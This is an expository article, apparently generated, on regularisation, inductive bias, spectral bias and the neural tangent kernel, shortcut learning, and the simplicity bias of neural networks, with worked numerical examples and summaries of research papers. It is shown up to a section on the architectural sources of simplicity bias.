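# Regularisation and the preference for natural features in neural networks

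## What regularisation, features and frequency mean

Regularisation is any penalty, constraint or procedure that makes a search favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Neural networks depend on it because training examples almost never determine what a network should do with new inputs. Researchers face the same problem when they study what a trained network has learned, because many different inputs activate the same part of it, and some of them look like nothing in the world. In both cases the answer depends on a preference, usually for something "natural", a word with several meanings that do not always agree.

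### Two searches

A neural network is a mathematical function. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Layers of neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes in this way and can use for its output, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur or the colour of the background.

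Training is a search over weights. Developers collect examples with known answers and define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent then changes the weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Feature visualisation searches over input images while the network's weights stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a classifier that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs. They chose a class and started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training picture. They computed how each pixel would have to change to raise the score of that class, changed the pixels accordingly, and repeated the process.

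Both searches have many equally good answers. For training, the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are enough to show this. The straight line y = x passes through all three, and so does the curve y = x + 10 sin(πx), because the sine term is zero at every whole number. Both have zero loss, but at x = 0.5 the line gives 0.5 and the curve gives 10.5. Replacing the 10 with any other number gives another perfect fit. Large models can also fit their training data in many ways. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) considers a linear model with more weights than there are training and test examples together. Some setting of its weights gives every training example the right label and every test example a label drawn at random, so zero training error is not, on its own, evidence that a model will do well on new data.

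The search over inputs also has no single right answer. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to several kinds of ball. Worse, a search without constraints tends to end in an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly but do not appear in photographs.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

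Explicit regularisation adds a term to the objective, the quantity that the search tries to raise or lower. Simonyan and colleagues maximised

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score of the chosen class for image I, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at zero only the score matters. As λ grows, extreme pixel values cost more than they add to the score. In training the sign flips, since the search minimises: loss plus λ times penalty.

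A penalty on steepness favours the line over the curve. Averaged between x = 0 and x = 2, the squared slope is 1 for the line and about 494 for the curve. The two fit the data equally well, so any λ above zero gives the line the lower penalised loss. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a more general example, a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. This model tends towards a straight line when the points lie on one and fits a curve when the data require it. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, on small and large datasets alike. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. A hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, would rule out a curve regardless of the data.

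Implicit regularisation is a by-product of the architecture or the optimiser, rather than a term in the objective. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs (1, 2) and the answer 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit exactly. Gradient descent changes the weights only in proportion to the inputs, so a search that starts at (0, 0) moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at the weights (1, 2). Their sum of squares is 5, the smallest of any pair that fits, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Hardt and Recht prove the general result for linear models, and add that an explicit penalty on the squared weights leads to the same solution as λ shrinks towards zero.

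For deep networks, which are not linear, the evidence is experimental. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) describes networks of increasing size trained without explicit regularisation. Test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to fit every training example. This also happened when five per cent of the labels were replaced at random. Most of the weight settings with zero training error would have done very badly on new data, but training did not end at them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments in which networks were trained with entirely random labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All but one of the architectures still fitted those labels with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, at its default strength. Since the penalty was too weak to prevent memorisation,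 it cannot be the whole reason the same networks generalise when the labels are real.

Inductive bias is everything about a learner, other than the data, that determines which function it learns among those that fit the data. It includes explicit penalties, the optimiser's tendencies and the architecture.

The distinction between explicit and implicit regularisation is not always clear. *Feature Visualization* describes a technique, preconditioning, that rescales the steps of an image search so that fine patterns build up more slowly. This changes which solutions the search reaches, but not the objective or its best solutions. The article leaves open whether preconditioning is "really a regularizer". Under the broad definition, it is an implicit one.

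### Function frequency and image frequency

Frequency measures how fast something varies. With image classifiers, two things vary, and *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between them.

Image frequency is how fast brightness or colour changes from one pixel to the next in a picture. An evenly grey image has only the lowest frequency, zero. Sharp edges, fine texture and noise add high frequencies.

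Function frequency describes how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. Xu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 784 pixels. If a small change in the brightness of one pixel can change the output a lot, the function has high frequency in the direction of that pixel. The term also applies when the input is not an image. For example, the straight line through the three points has low function frequency, while the oscillating curve has high function frequency.

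"Networks prefer low frequencies" could therefore refer to image frequency or function frequency. Spectral bias, the tendency of training to fit the low-frequency part of a target function first, concerns function frequency, so it does not imply that networks ignore fine texture. Two invented functions show that the two kinds of frequency are independent. The first multiplies an image, pixel by pixel, by a fine checkerboard of +1s and −1s and adds up the results. It responds only to the finest pattern an image can hold, but its output is linear in its input, which is about as smooth as a function can be. The second takes the average brightness of the image and returns the sine of a million times that number. It depends only on the lowest image frequency, but a tiny change in lighting can change its output greatly.

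*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) disturbed the training labels of CIFAR-10 with a wave whose function frequency and image frequency could be varied independently. With function frequency held constant, networks learned the wave more readily when it ran along patterns of low image frequency. The two frequencies are therefore distinct but related when the training data are photographs. This may be because natural images vary mostly at low image frequencies, which gives the network more examples to learn from there, or because of the architecture. The experiment does not decide between these explanations. The study also found that a single network's function frequency varies across its input space. The more accurate classifiers changed slowly between two images of the same class and sharply between images of different classes.

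In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on filtered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Accuracy reached 50 per cent on pictures that kept only high image frequencies and were almost invisible to people, and passed 30 per cent on pictures that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. Blind guessing would give 0.1 per cent. The fine patterns in high frequencies therefore carry enough information to classify by, but the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs relies on them.

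*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to that. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then split test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight cases in which the network classified the barely visible high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong, although the low-frequency part looks nearly the same as the original to a person. These chosen cases show that a network can rely on high-frequency patterns, but not how much it does so in general. *Beyond Compression* (2026) still lists sensitivity to such patterns as a known trait of vision models. It also cites work arguing that self-attention, the central operation of the newer transformer architecture, damps high image frequencies from layer to layer, so this sensitivity may vary with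 the architecture.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

A network generalises when it does well on inputs it was not trained on. The standard check is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, meaning the same source sampled in the same way. Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap as the expected loss on fresh examples from that distribution minus the average loss on the training examples. A small gap means that the network does about as well, on average, on new examples from the same distribution as on its training examples. It does not show how well the network will do on data from a new hospital, camera or season.

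*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A plain three-layer network learned position. It classified new images of the same kind easily but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other places. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the position rule, so here the architecture would have determined whether the network used it.

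In this example, shape is a reliable feature, meaning that it still predicts the label when the distribution changes. Position is a spurious feature, and a rule that relies on it is a shortcut. Simplicity does not distinguish reliable features from spurious ones. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) even defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and agrees with it on every training input. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit data with functions that have a short description, can therefore help within the training distribution and hurt outside it.

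### Spurious features and artefacts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation in the data a shortcut only when the model bases its decisions on it. Its running example is a classifier that uses the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds do appear more often in front of water, so this correlation comes from the world. If every waterbird photograph also carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the data was collected. A network can learn either. Whether using the background is a shortcut depends on the task, because a habitat classifier should rely on the background rather than the bird.

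Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not have used it, or it could do harm. All four reasons could apply in the case of a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had learned to recognise a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both differed between hospitals. Failure on new data matters most for generalisation, and it is the basis for defining a spurious feature as one that stops predicting the label when the distribution changes.

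In feature visualisation, an artefact is a pattern that the search method produces and that does not show how the network handles natural inputs. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise in unconstrained images to the way many networks shrink the image from layer to layer, by skipping or merging neighbouring positions. Each such step adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, which the search uses to decide how to change the pixels, so the pattern ends up in the picture. The unit does respond to the result, as networks also respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight changes that greatly alter the output. But if no photograph contains the pattern, it does not explain how the network classifies photographs.

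The two are hard to tell apart by eye. Fine, high-frequency texture in an optimised image may be a by-product of the gradient, or it may be one of the nearly invisible patterns that Yin and colleagues' networks used to classify ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) draws on signal processing, where an artefact is neither signal nor noise. A lens flare, for example, is produced by the lens, but its position depends on where the light source is. A pattern can therefore be useful for prediction and still be an artefact. Buckner also argues that the label depends on purpose, since a film director may want the flare. By the same reasoning, a pattern that doesn't help explain how a network processes photographs may be what someone testing its security is looking for.

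### What "natural" can mean

A natural function or image may be smooth, with output or brightness that changes gradually. It may be simple, with a short description. It may be previously seen, meaning the training data contain it or something close to it. Or it may be realistic, meaning it could pass for a genuine example even if the training data contain nothing like it.

Something can be natural in one of these senses but not in another. The parity function, which reports whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, takes one line to describe, but changing any one digit flips its output. It is therefore simple but far from smooth, and Xu and colleagues link networks' poor record in learning it to its high function frequency. A picture of a cow on a beach is realistic, but Geirhos and colleagues report that classifiers fail on such pictures when the cows in training stood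 on grass. An evenly grey square is smooth and simple but depicts nothing.

Even simplicity depends on a choice of language. Buckner recalls a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date and blue after it. "Grue" looks contrived, but a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green after it) would need to mention a date to define "green". Willard Quine replied that evolution had tuned human perception to similarities that were worth tracking. That gives people a practical reason to trust their sense of what is natural, but it doesn't guarantee that other properties predict less well.

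In feature visualisation, the choice of sense directly affects the pictures. Penalising high image frequencies smooths pictures by removing noise, but it also removes genuine edges. A model that has learned what photographs look like can serve as a prior, a standard for which images are plausible. This produces the most realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from the network and which from the prior.

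## Why training fits low frequencies first

Spectral bias is one reason training tends to find smooth functions among the many that fit the data. Gradient descent usually fits the slow variation in a target first and the fast variation later, if training lasts long enough. This order comes from how correcting the network's output at one input changes its output at others, so it depends on the data, the activation function and the form of the input. Changing these can weaken or even reverse the bias.

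### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1. The training data gave the sum's value at 200 evenly spaced points. The neurons used the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. During training, the researchers measured how much of each frequency the network's output contained. The lowest frequencies appeared first and the highest last.

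They then repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so the fastest wave contributed a hundred times as much to the initial loss as the slowest. The network still fitted the slow waves first, so training does not simply reduce the largest error first.

In another test, researchers trained a network on a similar sum of waves, then shifted all its weights by a set distance in random directions. Much smaller shifts were enough to degrade the fast waves in the output than the slow ones. A fast wave therefore seems to need a precise combination of weights, and such combinations fill only a small part of the space of possible weights, which matters even before training begins.

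Xu and colleagues independently found the same order at about the same time and called it the frequency principle. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), they split the spectrum of the training error into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and compared their averages.

### How a correction spreads

All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights. When gradient descent changes the weights to correct the output for one input, the outputs for other inputs move too. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a correction at one input carries over to another. For inputs x and x′ it is

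k(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) (∂f(x′)/∂w)

where the sum runs over all the weights w, and ∂f(x)/∂w is how fast the output at x changes as w increases. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, the kernel is large. If the two outputs depend on different weights, it is close to zero.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and let r(x) be the error at a training input x, meaning the output minus the right answer. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes each weight by −η Σ r(x′) ∂f(x′)/∂w, summed over the training inputs x′. Multiplying each weight's change by ∂f(x)/∂w and adding up the products gives the change in the output at x. For a small step, then,

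new r(x) = r(x) − η Σ k(x, x′) r(x′)

The error at each input now depends on the errors at all the others, but for certain patterns of error, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, the calculation is simple. When the kernel acts on an eigenfunction, it keeps the pattern's shape and only multiplies it by a number, the eigenvalue λᵢ. Any error on the training data is a sum of such patterns. Each step multiplies the part of the error along eigenfunction i by (1 − ηλᵢ), so if the kernel stays the same, the fraction that remains after t steps is

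(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ

An example with two neighbouring training inputs shows how much the eigenvalue affects the speed at which an error shrinks. Let the kernel be 0.505 between each input and itself, and 0.495 between the two. If the output is too high by 1 at both inputs, the corrections reinforce each other, and the eigenvalue of this shared error is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If the output is too high by 1 at one input and too low by 1 at the other, the corrections almost cancel, and the eigenvalue of this opposed error is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, each step leaves 90 per cent of the shared error but 99.9 per cent of the opposed error. After 50 steps, about 0.5 per cent of the shared error and 95 per cent of the opposed error remain. The opposed error needs almost 5,300 steps to shrink as far as the shared error does in 50.

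Larger steps speed up training only up to a limit. If the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, a limit of 2 in this example, the shared error grows. A step size of 1 removes the shared error in one step, but the opposed error still needs more than 500 steps to fall to 0.5 per cent.

The shared error has low frequency because it is the same at neighbouring inputs, while the opposed error changes sign from one to the next. The same reasoning applies to larger datasets, since the kernel is usually largest for nearby inputs. Neighbouring inputs need corrections in the same direction when the error varies slowly, so these corrections reinforce each other, but they cancel when the error oscillates.

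If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are exactly sine and cosine waves. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) gives the eigenvalues for a very wide two-layer ReLU network. These eigenvalues fall roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

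### Where the formula holds

The formula requires the kernel to stay nearly constant during training. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* that this holds in theory for networks whose layers become infinitely wide while the learning rate shrinks to zero. In a very wide network, many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output, so no single weight has to move far and the kernel hardly changes.

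The formula is exact for a linear model, which trains only the coefficients of fixed functions. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, distinguish two reasons a linear model may respond weakly to high frequencies. Training may be slow, or the fixed functions may be unable to represent those frequencies, in which case longer training doesn't help. Wang and Gu also point out that a sine wave is generally a mixture of several eigenfunctions, so lower frequencies do not always converge faster. Their proof that the lower frequency converges faster covers only pairs of waves that meet certain conditions.

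Rahaman and colleagues offer an explanation that does not need a constant kernel. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, and these must be steep for the output to oscillate quickly. The size of the weights limits how steep the pieces can be, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually. In the sine-wave experiments, the weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. But this argument gives only an upper limit on the strength of high frequencies, so it doesn't determine how long the network will take to fit a particular wave.

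### Spherical harmonics

Most data have far more dimensions than a circle. On a high-dimensional sphere, the counterparts of sine waves are spherical harmonics, wave patterns whose degree corresponds to frequency. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, studied how two-layer ReLU networks learn these harmonics.

They first proved that, given enough neurons and training examples, the error along any leading group of eigenfunctions shrinks at least at the rate set by the group's smallest eigenvalue, down to a small remainder. The result holds for any labels. It also covers networks too narrow to fit the whole target, which can still learn the parts with large eigenvalues.

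When the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. For even degrees k much smaller than the number of dimensions d, the proof gives a lower bound on the eigenvalue proportional to d^(1−k). In 100 dimensions, this bound is 10,000 times smaller for degree 4 than for degree 2.

To test the theory, Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden neurons on 1,000 inputs from a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The target was a sum of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The network learned them in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. It did the same on three uneven input distributions, for which the harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions.

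The experiment left out degree 3 because its eigenvalue is zero when the network's neurons have no bias terms (adjustable constants added to their inputs), as in this case. According to the theory, the network would never learn a degree-3 pattern, even though it varies more slowly than the degree-4 pattern that the network did learn. So the eigenvalues determine the order in which the network learns patterns, and frequency is a good guide to that order only when the eigenvalues fall as frequency rises.

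### Measuring the bias in image classifiers

Measuring the function frequencies of an image classifier directly would require samples from all over a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Rahaman and colleagues instead took two classes of handwritten digits and added a wave to the labels, so that the correct answer rose and fell slightly across the space of images. A low-frequency wave harmed performance on held-out digits, because the network learned it along with the real labels. With a high-frequency wave, the held-out error fell and then rose, as the network fitted the real labels before the wave. Stopping training when this error was lowest would have kept the network from learning most of the wave.

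Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended this test to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They took some of the probability in each label from the right class and spread it evenly over all ten, by an amount that followed the wave. To see whether a network had learned the wave, they compared its losses on held-out images under the original and altered labels. The networks learned sufficiently slow waves almost immediately and did not learn sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the training data. Wider networks learned a given wave more readily, so the bias weakened with width.

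This method requires training a new network for every wave. For a second measurement, the researchers used already trained networks, including ten ImageNet models. They blended one held-out image into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the class probabilities at each step. A Fourier transform of these probabilities showed how much of the variation along the path was high-frequency.

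On CIFAR-10, function frequency rose during training on paths between images of different classes but fell on paths between images of the same class. This difference grew when more training images, self-distillation or data augmentation improved accuracy. Self-distillation trains a new network on the outputs of an earlier one, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Mixup, a form of augmentation, blends pairs of images, and blending them too strongly reduced both the difference and the accuracy. Overall, the more accurate networks tended to have higher function frequency, even though their outputs varied more slowly within each class.

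This complicates the claim that low frequency means good generalisation. A classifier that varied slowly everywhere could not switch sharply from "cat" to "truck", so it would be unsure about many images near the boundary. A single frequency figure for the whole function would also obscure the difference between the two kinds of path. The kernel formula implies only that the network learns the target's high-frequency components late, which does not explain why frequency within a class should fall during training.

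The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. Frequency between classes rose during training, while frequency within classes fell in some networks and rose more slowly in others. In ResNet50, frequencies were higher within classes that had more varied pictures, possibly because these classes need a more complex function. All of this evidence is correlational, since better data or a better architecture changes many things besides frequency. The blended images are also unlike real photographs, so a network may behave differently on them than on the images used to measure its accuracy.

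### What changes the order

Real data are rarely spread evenly. Basri and colleagues found that the time a network needs to learn a wave on a circle is proportional to the square of the wave's frequency divided by the local density of the data. A wave of frequency 2 in a sparse region therefore takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 4 in a region with four times the density. In one of their examples, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the low-frequency part of the target where data were sparse. By then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part where data were dense. If the high-frequency part had been noise, no single stopping time would have let the network fit the low-frequency part everywhere while keeping the noise out. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias towards low frequencies persists on uneven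 data, and notes that most real training sets are highly clustered.

The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped curve in a plane and trained networks to reproduce high-frequency waves along it. The networks learned the waves more easily when the flower had more petals. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a curve that winds back and forth, so a target with a high frequency along the curve may have a low frequency across the plane.

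The activation function can strengthen or weaken the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes it as weaker for ReLU and other functions with kinks, which can represent non-smooth targets. But kinks alone do not remove the bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) compares ReLU with the Hat function, which also has kinks but rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. A Hat neuron responds only to a limited range of inputs, so correcting the output in one place has little effect far away.

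Hong and colleagues analysed a simplified one-dimensional network in which training changes only the output weights. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. With a suitably scaled Hat function, the ratio stays bounded, so all patterns should converge at similar speeds. In an experiment with three sine waves, networks using ReLU or the smooth function tanh showed spectral bias, but the Hat network did not. The Hat network also started from larger random weights (standard deviation 0.8 instead of 0.1), so the activation function may not account for the whole difference.

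Changing the form of the input can also remove the bias. Some networks take a position in a picture and return the colour there. With plain coordinates as input, they produce blurry pictures. Tancik and colleagues replaced each position v with Fourier features, the values of cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v) for many frequencies b. Two neighbouring positions have almost the same coordinates but can have quite different Fourier features, so a correction at one has less effect on the other. If this lowered the kernel between the two inputs in the earlier example from 0.495 to 0.25, the eigenvalues would be 0.755 and 0.255. The shared error would then shrink about three times as fast as the opposed error, instead of a hundred times as fast.

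Tancik and colleagues tested this on 32 points from a one-dimensional signal. When the features contained little high frequency, the network essentially never learned the signal's high-frequency parts. With more high frequency in the features, it learned all of them. The training error kept falling as they added more, but the error between the training points was lowest at an intermediate setting. Beyond that setting the network overfitted, so the bias towards low frequencies had been acting as a regulariser. For random features, the spread of the frequencies b mattered much more than the shape of their distribution. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), however, calls the bias a hindrance in scientific and engineering problems whose solutions contain fine detail.

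Whether networks learn low frequencies first depends on the input features. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses features centred on a chosen frequency and finds that networks learn frequencies near that value before lower ones. It concludes that training generally favours the principal modes of the dataset, the directions in which the inputs vary most. There is a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Wang and Pehlevan that a linear diffusion model first learns the directions with the largest variance. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that in images these directions are usually patterns of low image frequency.

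*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that are unusually common in the training data. Low frequencies would then be learned first because nature, or the way people collect data, supplies so many of them. The results on density and input features fit this idea but do not establish it. On an evenly covered circle, where the data favour no frequency, a ReLU network still learns slow waves first.

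### When the kernel changes

In networks of practical size, the weights move far enough during training to change the kernel. This is feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal features as well as how it combines them. The kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues can then change, so the simple formula no longer describes all of training.

Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) studied transformers in *Spectral Reach*. They trained Llama 2 language models of several sizes on short stories, and models of the same type to predict the next pixel in small images. Computing the full kernel would have taken too much processing, so they tracked its spectral position. This is the average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by their sum and weighted by how much of the current error lies along its eigenfunction. In the example with two inputs, spectral position would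 start at 0.5 if the shared and opposed errors were equal, and drop to about 0.01 after 50 steps, when almost all the remaining error is opposed.

Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, as expected if the models learned patterns with large eigenvalues first. It levelled off early in small models, while larger models reached lower values and lower losses. Vision transformers trained to classify images showed the same decline.

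Feature learning helped the models keep learning. As spectral position fell, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues grew, offsetting roughly one order of magnitude of the decline. When the researchers froze every layer except the last, the kernel could not change and this sum stayed constant. They also saw occasional sudden drops in spectral position, which they interpret as reorganisations of the network's features that make new patterns learnable.

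These measurements show the eigenvalue order in transformers too, but they do not show that language models learn low frequencies first. An eigenfunction's position in the spectrum is not enough to tell what the function looks like, and a sequence of words has no obvious counterpart to a sine wave. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether the eigenfunctions correspond to levels of linguistic structure, such as words and sentences.

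For strings of zeros and ones, sensitivity is a rough substitute for frequency. It is the number of single-digit changes to a string that would change the output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers favour functions with low sensitivity, and reports that the preference persists after training. The function FIRST returns the first digit of a string, so changing that digit always changes the output. Transformers learned FIRST in experiments with strings of practical length, although the theory implies that its sensitivity to that digit should make it impossible for them to learn.

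## Why network architectures favour simple functions

Neural networks favour simple functions even before training. An ordinary network with random weights usually computes a smooth or repetitive function, even though other weights would make it compute almost anything. Spectral bias is one form of this simplicity bias, which does not suit every task. Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's simplicity comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent.

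### The prior over functions

A network's prior over functions is the probability, for each function, that random weights will produce it. A single neuron with one binary input shows that this prior can be uneven. Suppose the neuron returns 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and that w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Four functions are possible: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse it. The output differs between x = 0 and x = 1 only if w has the opposite sign to b and a larger magnitude. Each condition independently holds half the time, so the output varies in a quarter of draws. By symmetry, the two constant functions each have probability 3/8, and the other two each have 1/8.

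Comparing larger networks requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list itself. No program can calculate this length for every string, so researchers use compression as a stand-in. Lempel-Ziv compression scans a string from left to right and adds each new pattern to a dictionary, so a small dictionary indicates a simple string. This method detects repetition but misses other kinds of order. For example, a short program can print the digits of pi, but they hardly compress.

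Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, start from a result that Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018. For ReLU networks that compute functions of binary digits, the probability P(f) of a function f roughly obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

where K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's list of outputs, and a and b are the same for every function. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024. This is only an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but a particular simple function can be rare too.

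The 2018 result did not establish that networks generalise because of their bias towards simple functions. ReLU networks have almost the same bias whatever the size of their random weights, so there was no weaker bias to compare it with.

### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing the size of the weights in networks that use tanh, an activation function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the weights from bell curves with standard deviations from 1 to 8. Tanh networks behave much like ReLU networks when the weights are small, but as the weights get larger, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and complex functions become more common.

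The researchers studied functions that take seven binary digits and return a single binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The networks had ten layers with 40 neurons each. To estimate the prior, the researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which function each set produced.

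They then chose target functions of varying complexity and used a variant of gradient descent to train networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them. They tested the networks on the other 64 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with the target on all the training inputs, and most of them do badly on the rest. For comparison, an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit, did no better than chance.

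On simple target functions, networks with a weight scale of 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with a scale of 8. Over 1,000 random starts, the networks with a scale of 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a scale of 8 typically learned a more complex one. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both groups did poorly on the most complex ones.

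### Why the bias must be strong

The networks with a weight scale of 8 still had a considerable simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability was only 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10^−14 and would almost certainly not appear in a hundred million draws.

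The difficulty is that complex functions are so numerous. The number of strings with complexity K roughly doubles with each extra bit, so it grows as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two effects cancel, so every level of complexity is equally likely. When α is 0.9, a function with 100 extra bits of complexity is 2^90 times less likely than a simpler one, but there are 2^100 times as many such functions. As a group, the more complex functions are therefore 1,024 times as likely as the simpler ones. In the experiment, the total probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity at a weight scale of 1, but concentrated on complex functions at a scale of 8.

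The researchers also used the prior to predict what training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, for example, has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying this probability by the prior predicts how complex the learned function will be. The predictions matched the main pattern in the trained networks across different targets and training set sizes, although the calculation does not include gradient descent. The test is coarse because it groups functions by complexity and considers only the few most accurate at each level.

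In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner did best when this limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as the limit increased beyond that. Raising the limit in this way made little difference to networks with a weight scale of 1. These networks' soft preference for simplicity had much the same effect as a hard limit, without requiring anyone to know the target's complexity in advance.

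Larger datasets gave similar results. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, fully connected tanh networks made more test errors as the weight scale or the number of layers increased. When the researchers gave some of the MNIST digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the networks more strongly biased towards simple functions shrank. They could not calculate the full prediction for datasets of this size, so the explanation here rests on the results' resemblance to those of the smaller experiment.

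### Architecture or gradient descent?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of an architecture that produce the bias. They gave networks random weights, calculated the outputs on a grid of points and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

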